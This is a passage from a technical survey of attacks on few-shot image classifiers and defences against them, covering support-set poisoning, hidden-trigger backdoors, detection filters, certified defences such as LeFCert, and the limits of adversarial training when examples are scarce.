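Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021), in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, introduced an attack on the support set of a classifier that has already finished its meta-learning. They found that it can push accuracy on unaltered queries below chance. Their 2022 paper, *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, gives the full experiments for a version of the attack with this objective:

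$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(\text{classifier built from } S+\delta,\; Q\big)$$

Here $S$ is the support set, whose labels stay correct, and $Q$ is a set of labelled queries that the attacker holds, called the seed queries. The attacker searches with PGD, as in a query attack, but the gradient passes back through the construction of the classifier, so the attacker chooses all the altered images together for their joint effect. The attacker needs the support set, the model's weights, and enough labelled images of the same classes to serve as seed queries.

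The main experiments used Simple CNAPs, which combines a prototype head with an extractor that adjusts to each support set. Oldewage and colleagues also attacked MAML, ProtoNet and CNAPs (the model Simple CNAPs builds on) and report similar results. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark built from several image collections, and had support sets of up to 500 images in total. The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class and could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13/255. The relative drops below are calculated from the published accuracies.

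| Images | No attack | Seed queries | New queries | Relative drop, new queries | New queries, simpler attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 91% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 88% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 86% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 72% | 42.8% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 69% | 78.7% |
| Quick, Draw! sketches | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 44% | 57.7% |
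| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 24% | 85.8% |

The attack remains mostly effective on queries that the attacker never saw. The last column shows a simpler alternative, the swap attack, in which the attacker alters each image separately as if it were a query and then puts the results in the support set. On aircraft, the classifier loses only 17% of its accuracy under the swap attack, so most of the first attack's damage there comes from designing the altered images together.

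One possible cause of the 91% drop is that features not trained against attacks move very far. Altering a fifth of each class moves a prototype by at most a fifth of the feature shift, but even that can be a large distance. If the shift grows roughly in proportion to the budget, a fifth of the shift at 13/255 is about the shift a query attack produces at 2.6/255, and the undefended DN4 model lost nearly all its accuracy at that budget. The attacker here also corrupts every class at once, and the altered images may cause Simple CNAPs to adjust its extractor badly. No experiment has tested these causes separately.

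Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, tested whether the harm also carries over to new tasks. They altered all five support images of one class on miniImageNet and CUB, with a perturbation budget of up to 12/255, while varying the other four classes. The resulting images caused very high misclassification rates in new tasks with new queries and different competing classes. The attack succeeded less often and less consistently when they applied the same pixel changes to other photographs of the class. Its success rate also fell when they altered only one of the five images, as the $r/K$ argument predicts.

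Some attackers target a single query. *FCert* (2024) describes an attack that slightly alters a correctly labelled support image so that its features nearly match those of the chosen query. For example, a heron photograph still looks like a heron, but its features nearly match those of a particular kestrel photograph. In a 1-shot task, this moves the heron prototype almost all the way to the kestrel query, whereas in a 5-shot task one such image moves it only a fifth of the way.

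### Attackers without the victim's model

Support poisoning is much weaker when the attacker designs it on a different model from the one under attack. Oldewage and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with the perturbation budget raised to 30% of the pixel range. They describe changes of this size as mostly imperceptible, though 30% is nearly ten times the usual budget of 8/255.

| Model under attack | No attack | Whole support set altered | Half altered |
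| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's own model | about 54% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Same extractor, task adjustment off | about 50% | 4.6% | 32.7% |
| Separately trained extractor | about 40% | 10.2% | 28.9% |

When the attacker has full access, altering half the support set does almost as much damage as altering all of it. Against a separately trained extractor, the classifier loses only 28% of its accuracy when half the set is altered. The swap attack did about as well as the joint attack on this extractor, with accuracies of 9.0% and 29.9%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 10% of the range, the swap attack did better, lowering accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while the joint attack lowered it only to 41.8%.

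Oldewage and colleagues suspected that their attack transferred poorly because it was too closely fitted to one model and support set, or because the attacker's and victim's models drew different boundaries. They varied the clean images during the search, randomly switched off parts of the attacker's extractor, and relabelled the support set to match the victim's predictions. Relabelling helped both attacks, but none of these changes gave the joint attack a clear advantage. They conclude that poor transfer prevents the attack from being used in practice, since attackers rarely have access to the victim's model. This understates the risk to a classifier built on a publicly released extractor, because the attacker can download the same weights.

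### Hiding a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters training images so that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer when a query contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and works normally otherwise. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could alter only the support set, not the base-class data or the pre-trained extractor. They first tried six established backdoor attacks on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, and all six worked poorly.

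With only 25 images in the support set, the classifier couldn't easily learn both the real classes and the attacker's trigger. When few images carried the trigger, the classifier didn't learn it, and when many did, accuracy on clean images fell. Established triggers made this worse because they barely changed an image's features, so the classifier had little to distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

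The attacker also risks detection because the owner can look through 25 photographs. Backdoor attacks on ordinary datasets usually alter under 10% of the images, but altering even one image in a class of five changes 20% of that class. A wolf labelled as a bowl, or the same odd patch on several pictures, is easy to notice.

Liu and colleagues' own attack avoids both problems. It uses a trigger whose features are far from those of ordinary images. It then changes every support image by at most 8/255 to move the target class's features closer to the trigger's and the other classes' features further away. All labels stay correct, and the trigger never appears in the support set.

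The table gives the attack success rate (the share of queries with the trigger that are classified as the attacker's chosen class) and natural accuracy. Even a clean model picks that class about 20% of the time, because there are five classes. Baseline++ is a transfer method that fits a new last layer to the support set.

| Model | Clean: success, accuracy | Best success among seven older attacks, with accuracy | New attack: success, accuracy |
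| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline++ | 19.2%, 71.4% | 69.8%, 65.3% | 89.1%, 65.5% |
| MAML | 18.1%, 65.2% | 77.1%, 58.6% | 81.2%, 63.6% |
| ProtoNet | 17.3%, 69.9% | 21.1%, 50.5% | 60.1%, 61.6% |

The older attacks had almost no effect on ProtoNet, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the fact that it doesn't train on the support set. On MAML, one older attack came within about four points of the new one, though it used a visible trigger and lowered natural accuracy more. The new attack lowered natural accuracy by 1.6 to 8.3 points, but a user who never had a clean support set can't detect the drop.

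This attack succeeded 77.1% of the time with one example per class, and its success rate rose until about 15 examples per class, because the attacker altered every image regardless of $K$. The $r/K$ argument doesn't apply when the whole support set is corrupt. A small support set still means less work for the attacker, who has to alter 25 images instead of thousands. Against Baseline++, altering only the target class gave a 54.0% success rate, and altering only the other four classes gave 73.8%.

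The backdoor was hard to remove. After ten more rounds of training on the clean originals of the support images, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The classifier's anomaly score on Neural Cleanse, a standard test for backdoors, was 0.67, well below the threshold of 2 for flagging a classifier. The attack also worked with image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, succeeding 81.8% to 99.9% of the time.

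The attack has two practical limits. The trigger is invisible in the support set but visible at test time, when it is a 16 × 16 patch on an 84 × 84 query, about 3.6% of the picture. Shrinking it to 6 × 6 cut the success rate to 36.6%. The attacker also needs the victim's extractor. When Liu and colleagues designed the altered images on one extractor and used them on another, the success rate was about 20%, the rate a clean model gives by chance. Designing the images on several extractors together raised the rate to just over 40%.

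### Comparing support examples with one another

One defence is to check whether the support images of a class agree. Tan and colleagues held out one of five images and classified it using the other four. Altered images passed this check more easily than clean ones because the attack had moved them away from the real class as a group. On miniImageNet with ProtoNet, the classifier correctly classified 67.9% of clean held-out images and 99.9% of PGD-altered ones.

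Their detector therefore filters the four images and looks at how much the classifier's opinion of the fifth changes. If $A$ is the set of four images, $q$ the held-out image, $h$ the list of class scores and $F$ the filter, the detector computes

$$U = \lVert h(F(A),q)-h(A,q)\rVert_1$$

and flags the support set if $U$ exceeds a threshold. The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Tan and colleagues trained it on clean images to preserve their features as well as their appearance. Filtering hardly changes the scores for a clean class, but it removes much of the attacker's fine adjustment from an altered one.

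The detection score is the chance that an altered support set gets a higher $U$ than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On miniImageNet, RelationNet, a few-shot model that learns its own measure of similarity, scored 0.999 against PGD and 0.979 against a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Checking only whether predicted labels changed gave 0.451 and 0.723, so most of the evidence of an attack comes from how much the scores change. Simple median smoothing also worked well as a filter, but random noise was unreliable.

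Detection was weaker when the attacker altered only one image out of five. If the detector holds out that image, the filter isn't applied to it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits to reduce this risk, and they note that altering a single image also does less harm. The method can't run in a 1-shot task, where one altered image does the most damage, because holding out the only image leaves nothing to compare it with.

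The attackers in these experiments also did not try to evade the filter. One who knew about it could look for changes that get past it, so high detection scores against unaware attackers are weak evidence of how well the filter would work in that case. Oldewage and colleagues instead proposed a form of adversarial training, and report that it significantly improves robustness to both support and query attacks.

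### Guarantees for a limited number of altered images

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer to a given query, so it also covers attackers who know the defence. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* introduces LeFCert, a certified defence for few-shot classifiers built on CLIP. In its threat model, the attacker knows everything about the system and may replace up to $T$ support images, in any classes, with any images.

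For each class, LeFCert measures the distance from the query to each of the $K$ support images, discards the $M$ largest and $M$ smallest distances, and combines the rest. Suppose a query's distances to five kestrel images are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and its distances to five heron images are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With $M = 2$, only the middle distance counts, so the kestrel scores 0.4 and the heron 0.9. An attacker who replaces two kestrel images can raise the kestrel score to at most 0.6. Replacing two heron images can bring the heron score no lower than 0.7, and replacing one of each can at worst give 0.5 and 0.8. The answer stays "kestrel" in every case because the kestrel score is still the smaller one. With a plain average, the answer could change to "heron". The distances LeFCert uses can be as large as 2, so replacing two images could raise the kestrel average from 0.4 to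 1.1, above the heron average of 0.9.

*FCert* had already used this trimming. LeFCert adds the distance from the query to CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a kestrel". An attacker who controls only support images can't alter this distance. LeFCert gives the text more weight when the support images match it, and trims the measure of that match too.

Certified accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier gets right and for which the guarantee holds. The results are for 5-way 10-shot tasks, which have 50 support images in total.

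| Dataset | Method | None altered | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-FS | *FCert* | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | *FCert* | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB | *FCert* | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

These percentages come from only 50 queries per dataset, so each query counts for two percentage points and small differences are meaningless. A separate test used 500 queries but only one support set per dataset. In that test, LeFCert's certified accuracy with four altered images was 90% on CIFAR-FS and 71% on tieredImageNet. A variant that accounts for the attacker having to use the same altered support set against every query raised these figures to 94% and 85%.

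The guarantee disappears at five because the attacker can put all five altered images in one class, where they make up half the examples. Trimming four from each end leaves at least one of them in the score. (A certified accuracy of 0% means that the proof no longer applies, not that an attack would always succeed.) This kind of trimming is sure to remove every altered image only if there are at most $\lfloor (K-1)/2\rfloor$ of them, which is four for K = 10 and two for K = 5. Tolerating even one altered image takes at least three examples per class, so a 1-shot classifier gets no guarantee.

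The basic method seems to reduce natural accuracy only slightly, since LeFCert matches or beats the other certified methods on unaltered support sets. But the exact reduction is unknown because the experiments don't include an undefended classifier built on the same CLIP model.

Two variants of LeFCert offer guarantees against more altered images, but both have lower natural accuracy on CIFAR-FS. They assume that the attacker can make only small changes to each image, and they average its features over 1,000 noisy copies so that a small change can't move the average far. The simpler variant has 76% natural accuracy on CIFAR-FS, compared with 98% for basic LeFCert. The other first removes the noise with a diffusion model, and its natural accuracy is 68% on CIFAR-FS but 96% on tieredImageNet, where it certifies 48% of queries with seven altered images. It takes about an hour to process 50 queries,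 compared with 5.5 seconds for basic LeFCert.

These variants allow only very small changes, with a total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) of at most 0.1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour photograph by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, more than 17 times the limit. The basic guarantee doesn't limit the size of the changes, but it protects only against changes to support images. An attacker who alters the query shifts its distances to all the support images at once, and trimming can't remove that shift.

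## Why do defences built for data-rich classifiers fall short?

The standard defences against altered queries come from research on classifiers with thousands of labelled images per class. They include adversarial training, cleaning each input before classifying it, and adding unlabelled or generated images. Most of them need many images of the classes to be recognised, which a few-shot task lacks. Adversarial training on the support set fails because the set is small, but input cleaning and denoising did badly in few-shot tests mainly because the generators and networks were weak.

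### Attacking the support images

The defence needing the least computation would be to keep an ordinary network and attack the support images while fitting it to the new task. If this worked, the extractor would not need retraining. Goldblum and colleagues tried it in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* on undefended MAML, which can change all its layers during fitting. The network took ten training steps on support images altered with 7-step PGD. Each pair below gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy.

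| Task | Clean support images | Attacked support images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 45.04%, 0.03% | 33.18%, 0.20% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 60.25%, 0.03% | 32.45%, 1.55% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | 91.50%, 68.46% | 91.60%, 74.66% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | 97.12%, 82.28% | 97.71%, 87.94% |

On 5-shot miniImageNet, the defence lowered natural accuracy by almost 28 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points. It did help on Omniglot's handwritten characters, where the undefended network already withstood most attacks.

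Attacking the support images during training adds little robustness even when the extractor is already robust. When Goldblum and colleagues first meta-trained MAML on attacked queries, attacking the support images as well raised robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet only from 23.07% to 23.29%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash fitted a linear head to an adversarially trained extractor in 1-shot tasks. Robust accuracy was 19.56% with clean support images, 18.83% with 7-step attacks on them and 19.01% with 20-step attacks. The attacks showed no benefit. Subramanya and Pirsiavash interpret the results as a drop and suspect that the head became biased towards attacks on those particular images, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 0.4 points, so the test doesn't firmly establish harm.

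Another drawback of attacking support images during meta-learning is that the network can come to depend on those attacks. Goldblum and colleagues meta-trained one MAML model on attacked queries only and another on attacked queries and support images. On 5-shot Omniglot, the second model had 95.65% robust accuracy if the user also attacked the new support set, but 77.73% if the user left it clean. The model trained on attacked queries only reached about 96% either way.

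### What an attacked copy adds

An attacker computes the altered image from the original image, its label and the current network, so the altered image adds no information about the class beyond what those three already contain. Adversarial training on thousands of photographs of kestrels can teach a network which changes to ignore across the whole range of kestrels, but training on one photograph can only teach it to ignore changes around that photograph, with whatever is untypical about it.

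The Gaussian model shows how little this helps. The worst permitted attack lowers a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so adversarial training on a single example $x$ of class +1 looks for weights $w$ of a fixed total length that maximise $\langle w,x\rangle-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, and the best choice is proportional to

$$w_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i|-\epsilon,\,0)$$

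Ordinary training would use $w_i = x_i$, so the only effect is to move every weight towards zero by $\epsilon$.

In the earlier worked example, about 42% of the weights learned from one example have the wrong sign. Moving every weight by 0.5, the attacker's budget, sets the smallest to zero, but 38% of all weights still have the wrong sign. The average score under attack moves from about 4.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and robust accuracy stays at about 0.01%. Nine more real examples would raise robust accuracy to 99.6% without adversarial training.

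Training against a much larger budget than the attacker's helps in this model. At 20 times the attacker's budget, only the largest weights remain, and robust accuracy rises to about half, with natural accuracy at about 95%. The gain comes from discarding weak evidence, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights would do this just as well without adversarial training.

### Training on other classes

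A defender can instead use the base classes, which have plenty of images. Li and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption of adversarial training that the training and test images come from the same distribution. A network trained under attack to tell dogs from lorries has learned to protect the features that separate them, but a kestrel and a wren may differ in other features.

Their solution is to match tasks instead of images. They treat a whole few-shot task as one sample and assume that tasks built from base classes resemble tasks built from novel classes. Training then draws mock tasks, each with a support set $S_i$ and queries $Q_i$, and minimises the loss on clean and attacked queries together:

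$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{x\in Q_i}\Big[L(x,S_i,y)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,S_i,y)\Big]$$

The network practises on mock tasks in which it separates a few unfamiliar classes under attack, as it must in the real task. This assumes that the robustness it learns will carry over to the novel classes of the real task, which the mock tasks never contain. The assumption is reasonable for miniImageNet, where all 100 classes come from one collection, but much less so for a network that practises on photographs of everyday objects and then has to classify X-rays.

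Li and colleagues tested the idea on DN4 with 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. One pair of networks learned to classify all 64 base classes at once, and the other pair trained on mock tasks. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method.

| Training on base classes | No attack | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All classes at once, undefended | 53.64% | 22.03% | 18.30% | 16.43% |
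| All classes at once, adversarial | 52.59% | 44.59% | 35.15% | 31.93% |
| Mock tasks, undefended | 70.84% | 17.25% | 7.23% | 5.57% |
| Mock tasks, adversarial | 67.30% | 55.23% | 41.91% | 32.89% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the defence transfers better when the network is trained on mock tasks. At an attack budget of 0.003, adversarial training with mock tasks gives 10.64 points more accuracy than adversarial training without them. But mock tasks already give the undefended network a 17-point lead before any attack, so they make DN4 a better classifier rather than improving the transfer of the defence. At a budget of 0.01, the lead under attack is less than a point, and the network trained on mock tasks loses a larger share of its accuracy (51%, compared with 39% for the other network).

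The table also shows that robustness carries over to disjoint classes. Ordinary adversarial training on the 64 base classes nearly doubled accuracy on the novel ones at a perturbation budget of 0.01, from 16.43% to 31.93%. The defence is weaker when the classes differ, but it still helps. Later comparisons disagree about whether meta-learning is better than plain robust transfer.

Some defences can't work without fixed classes. One part of adversarial training with domain adaptation keeps a centre for each class's output scores, which is impossible when the classes change with every task, so Li and colleagues had to leave that part out. Under PGD at 0.01, the remaining method had 25.42% accuracy on miniImageNet, below the 27.51% of plain adversarial training. Adversarial logit pairing, which encourages similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy, doesn't need fixed classes and reached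 32.24%.

### Cleaning the query

Other defences are designed to remove the attack before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. DefenseGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce realistic images. It replaces each query with the closest image the GAN's generator can produce, on the theory that a generator trained on clean images can't reproduce the attacker's changes. The super-resolution defence smooths the query with a filter, then uses a second network to restore the lost detail.

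Both defences need a network that has learned what relevant images look like, and five photographs are too few to train one. Goldblum and colleagues got around this by training both networks on all of CIFAR-100, which includes the novel classes of CIFAR-FS, so the defences had far more relevant data than a few-shot user would. They also replaced DefenseGAN's original generator with a stronger one, because the original couldn't represent even these small pictures well enough. They report the following results for 5-shot CIFAR-FS, all with R2-D2.

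| Defence | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% | 35% |
| DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% | 20% |
| Meta-learning with attacked queries | 69.25% | 44.80% | 35% |

DefenseGAN lost the smallest share of its accuracy under attack, so it removed much of the attacker's influence, but it also removed much of what distinguishes the classes and cut natural accuracy by more than half. The natural accuracies reported for the two cleaning methods are identical, which would be a surprising coincidence, so one of them may be a copying error. The robust figures may also be too favourable, since Goldblum and colleagues note that newer attacks had already badly weakened DefenseGAN.

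Goldblum and colleagues describe input cleaning as ineffective in the few-shot regime. But the GAN in their experiment had hundreds of images of every novel class, so the result is better evidence that the GAN was too weak than that cleaning fails when data is scarce. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, a defence that purifies features from a large pre-trained model did work with four example pictures, although the task was spotting damage, not telling classes apart.

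Denoising blocks combine a classical smoothing operation with a small learned layer to reduce the noise that an attack produces in a network's intermediate features. Very large ImageNet networks with these blocks achieved the best robustness then known against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. Goldblum and colleagues added the same blocks at various depths to R2-D2's small feature extractor and trained it adversarially. The best version had 31.14% robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet, slightly below the 31.52% achieved without a block.

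The few labelled examples are an unlikely cause here too, because the blocks are part of the extractor, which learns from the base classes and not from the support set. Goldblum and colleagues mention the small size of their networks. Testing the blocks in a large extractor with the same support sets would show whether size was the cause.

### Unlabelled images

If robustness needs more examples, a defender could use unlabelled ones. Xiong and colleagues review two methods that do this by pseudo-labelling, one by Uesato and colleagues and one by Carmon and colleagues. A classifier trained on the labelled images assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and robust training then uses both sets. In the Gaussian model, unlabelled examples can make up for missing labelled ones, though it takes more unlabelled examples than the labelled ones they replace. Both methods also improved robustness on CIFAR-10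 and SVHN.

Pseudo-labelling works well in the Gaussian model because even a classifier built from one example labels nearly all clean inputs correctly. Few-shot image classifiers are much less accurate. An undefended R2-D2 built from one example per class classifies 55.22% of miniImageNet queries correctly, so about 45% of its pseudo-labels would be wrong. With five examples per class, about 27% would be wrong. Najafi and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, identify uncertain labels as the biggest risk of this approach and calculate how many labelled examples are needed to offset it.

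The defender also needs unlabelled pictures of the novel classes. Someone with a folder of bird photographs and time to label only five already has them, but someone with the only five photographs of a rare species has no others to use.

In few-shot learning, the evidence that extra unlabelled images improve robustness is modest. Subramanya and Pirsiavash compare their results with a robust version of MAML called OFA, which has two variants that use such images. On CIFAR-FS, the better variant raised robust accuracy from 26.15% to 29.33% with one example per class and from 32.62% to 35.3% with five. That variant also adds a contrastive training objective, so some of the gain may come from the objective rather than the images.

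### Generated images

A generator could supply the missing images. Xiong and colleagues report that GAN-generated images have considerably improved robust accuracy on several standard datasets without additional real images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found consistent gains from diffusion-generated images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These datasets have hundreds or thousands of real images per class for a generator to learn from.

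A generator trained only on the support set has as few examples to learn from as the classifier does. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026) tested several generators on radar images with two, four or eight labelled examples per class. One diffusion model produced near-copies of its training images, and two other modern generators failed to learn at all. Near-copies add about as little to a support set as attacked copies do. The paper's own GAN did produce varied images, so not every generator fails with this little data.

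Most newer methods start from a generator already trained on an enormous number of images. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to a new subject with as few as 20 to 50 real images by training a small set of added weights. *Beyond Objects* (2025) uses five or ten real images per class to adapt a text-to-image model, then generates 100 more.

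A pre-trained generator weakens the objection that generating data requires images of the class, because its training data supply them. How much it helps depends on what the generator has already learned. In the 5-shot tests in *Beyond Objects*, the best of the earlier methods reached 92.76% accuracy on pet breeds but 44.37% on aircraft types, the subject the generator had learned least about. A class with few images anywhere probably has few in the generator's training data too.

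Even with synthetic data, one real example per class can be too few. The method in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) clearly beat its baseline with four or eight real images per class, but did worse with one. When it used only synthetic images, its gains were marginal. According to Xiong and colleagues, a related approach to robust training gives generated images less weight than real ones and chooses the weight by cross-validation, which requires held-out labelled images that a 1-shot user doesn't have.

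All these few-shot results measure accuracy without an attacker. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) comes a little closer. It generates 500 images per class from 16 or 32 labelled medical images, using extra labelled images to guide the generator, then tests the classifier on queries with random specks, blur or heavy compression. But as in the Gaussian model, resistance to random damage doesn't imply resistance to an attacker.

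A few hundred generated images may also not be enough for adversarial training from scratch. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 real training images per class, and it still classified fewer than half of the attacked test images correctly. Generated images might be more useful for fitting a head to an extractor that is already robust. Unlike the generated feature vectors that Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested, they would give the defender pixels to attack during training.

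### When adversarial training overfits

With few examples, adversarial training can even make a classifier easier to fool. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier on simple data. One coordinate of each input is the signal, $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker may change only the signal coordinate, by less than $r/2$. The learner has fewer examples than each input has coordinates, and chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

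Training against attacks of size $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ is equivalent to moving the training examples towards the true boundary before fitting. This brings the classes closer together along the signal coordinate, but the noise coordinates still separate the few training examples as well as before. In the best-fitting classifier, the weight on the signal is proportional to $r-2\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, while the combined weight on the noise stays at $2\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the noise and grows as examples become scarcer. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely more on accidental differences between its training examples.

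The theorem gives approximate numbers for a case with 1,000 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1, $r = 12$, and a budget of 4.5 in both training and testing.

| Training examples | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 59% |
| 50 | 98% | 69% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 94% |

Adversarial training hurts in every row, but much less with 500 examples than with 10 or 50. Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who covers a 2 × 2 patch. Adversarial training led to more errors under attack than ordinary training did when the training subset was small, and to fewer when it was large.

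These attacks remove part of the signal, as a sticker on a road sign would, and a person can see them. The usual attack at 8/255 makes tiny changes across the whole image, and the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training backfires against it. In the Gaussian example with small changes to every coordinate, adversarial training on one example helped slightly. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry that adversarial training may backfire against patches, poor lighting and blur, but only a possible explanation for the small drop that Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured.

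When examples are scarce, robust training can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses a toy regression problem in which the robust solution has a more complicated shape than the ordinary one. With few examples, robust training led to higher error than ordinary training on new, unaltered inputs. The difference shrank as the sample grew, and robust training eventually had the lower error.

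Overfitting may also affect the base classes, even though they have more images. Subramanya and Pirsiavash kept a running average of the extractor's weights during adversarial training, then used it for the novel classes. With a linear head on 5-shot miniImageNet, this raised robust accuracy from 27.96% to 30.63%. They attribute the gain to better generalisation. It needed no new images, so training without averaging had not made full use of the base data.

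### The cost of computing attacks

Goldblum and colleagues measured how much the attack steps slow down few-shot training on four graphics cards. The figures below cover all 60 passes of training.

| Model | Ordinary meta-learning | With attacked queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoNet | 2.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| R2-D2 | 4.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| MetaOptNet | 19.5 hours | 92.6 hours |

Larger networks take longer to train. Subramanya and Pirsiavash needed about 90 hours to train a large network adversarially on all the base classes at once, and about 100 hours to meta-train it on attacked queries.

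The extra computation needed for adversarial training on the base classes has little to do with scarcity, since those classes have plenty of data and a developer trains on them only once. Attacking the support images, however, has to be repeated by the user for every new task. R2-D2 normally fits its head with a single small matrix calculation, whereas adversarial fitting alternates between attacking the support images and refitting the head. This loses much of the speed that makes few-shot methods attractive when new classes appear often.

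## Which methods make few-shot classifiers more robust, and by how much?

The most successful defences make the feature extractor robust before the novel task begins, so a user can fit an ordinary head to clean support images. Researchers disagree about how to train that extractor. Adversarial querying attacks the query images of mock few-shot tasks during training, while robust transfer applies standard adversarial training to all the base classes at once. The best published robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet is around 50% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where undefended models get every query wrong.

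### Adversarial querying

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein write the goal of adversarial querying as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the procedure that fits the network's weights $\theta$ to a support set $S$, and $F_{A(\theta,S)}$ is the finished classifier. Each round of training goes as follows:

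1. The algorithm draws a mock task from the base classes, with support images and queries.
2. It fits a classifier to the clean support images, as a user would.
3. It holds that classifier fixed and alters each query with seven steps of PGD.
4. It measures the loss on the altered queries and updates $\theta$, passing the gradient back through the fitting in step 2.

In ProtoNet, for example, if an altered kestrel query falls near the heron prototype, the update changes where the extractor places both that query and the clean support photographs. The extractor therefore learns features that produce a robust classifier even when the classifier is fitted in the ordinary way to clean images.

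The loss on attacked queries directly estimates the error the defender wants to reduce, which is the error on attacked images after the classifier is fitted to clean support images. Attacking only the support images would instead train for high accuracy on clean queries after fitting to attacked support images. Attacking both doubles the number of attacks to compute and prepares the network for altered support images, which a user with a trusted support set will never have. It also lowered both natural and robust accuracy when Goldblum and colleagues trained MAML for 5-shot miniImageNet. Attacking only the queries gave 33.45% natural and 23.07% robust accuracy, while attacking the support images too gave 29.98% and 22.55%.

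Adversarial querying can use other robust losses, such as TRADES, which trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Goldblum and colleagues found that using TRADES in the query step raised robust accuracy marginally at best and lowered natural accuracy.

### The first comparison with robust transfer

Goldblum and colleagues compared adversarial querying with robust transfer and ADML (adversarial meta-learning) on 5-shot miniImageNet. ADML, a 2018 variant of MAML, was the first attempt to make meta-learning robust, but its inventors had tested it only against a weak attack. The relative drops are calculated from the published accuracies.

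| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2-D2, undefended | 73.01% | 0.00% | 100% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% | 61% |
| R2-D2, robust transfer | 39.13% | 25.33% | 35% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 57.87% | 31.52% | 46% |

Adversarial querying has the highest robust accuracy, but its best model uses R2-D2 while ADML uses MAML, so the two differ in meta-learner as well as training method. When both used MAML, adversarial querying was still almost five percentage points more accurate than ADML under attack, but 14 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

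Robust transfer lost a smaller share of its accuracy under attack than adversarial querying did, but it came second because it classified so few clean queries correctly. With prototypes, its natural accuracy was even lower, at 31.14% compared with 52.04% for adversarial querying. These are poor results for five examples per class. Other groups have since obtained about 60% natural accuracy from plain robust transfer on the same benchmark, so Goldblum and colleagues' transfer baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be.

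### Robust transfer with borrowed centroids

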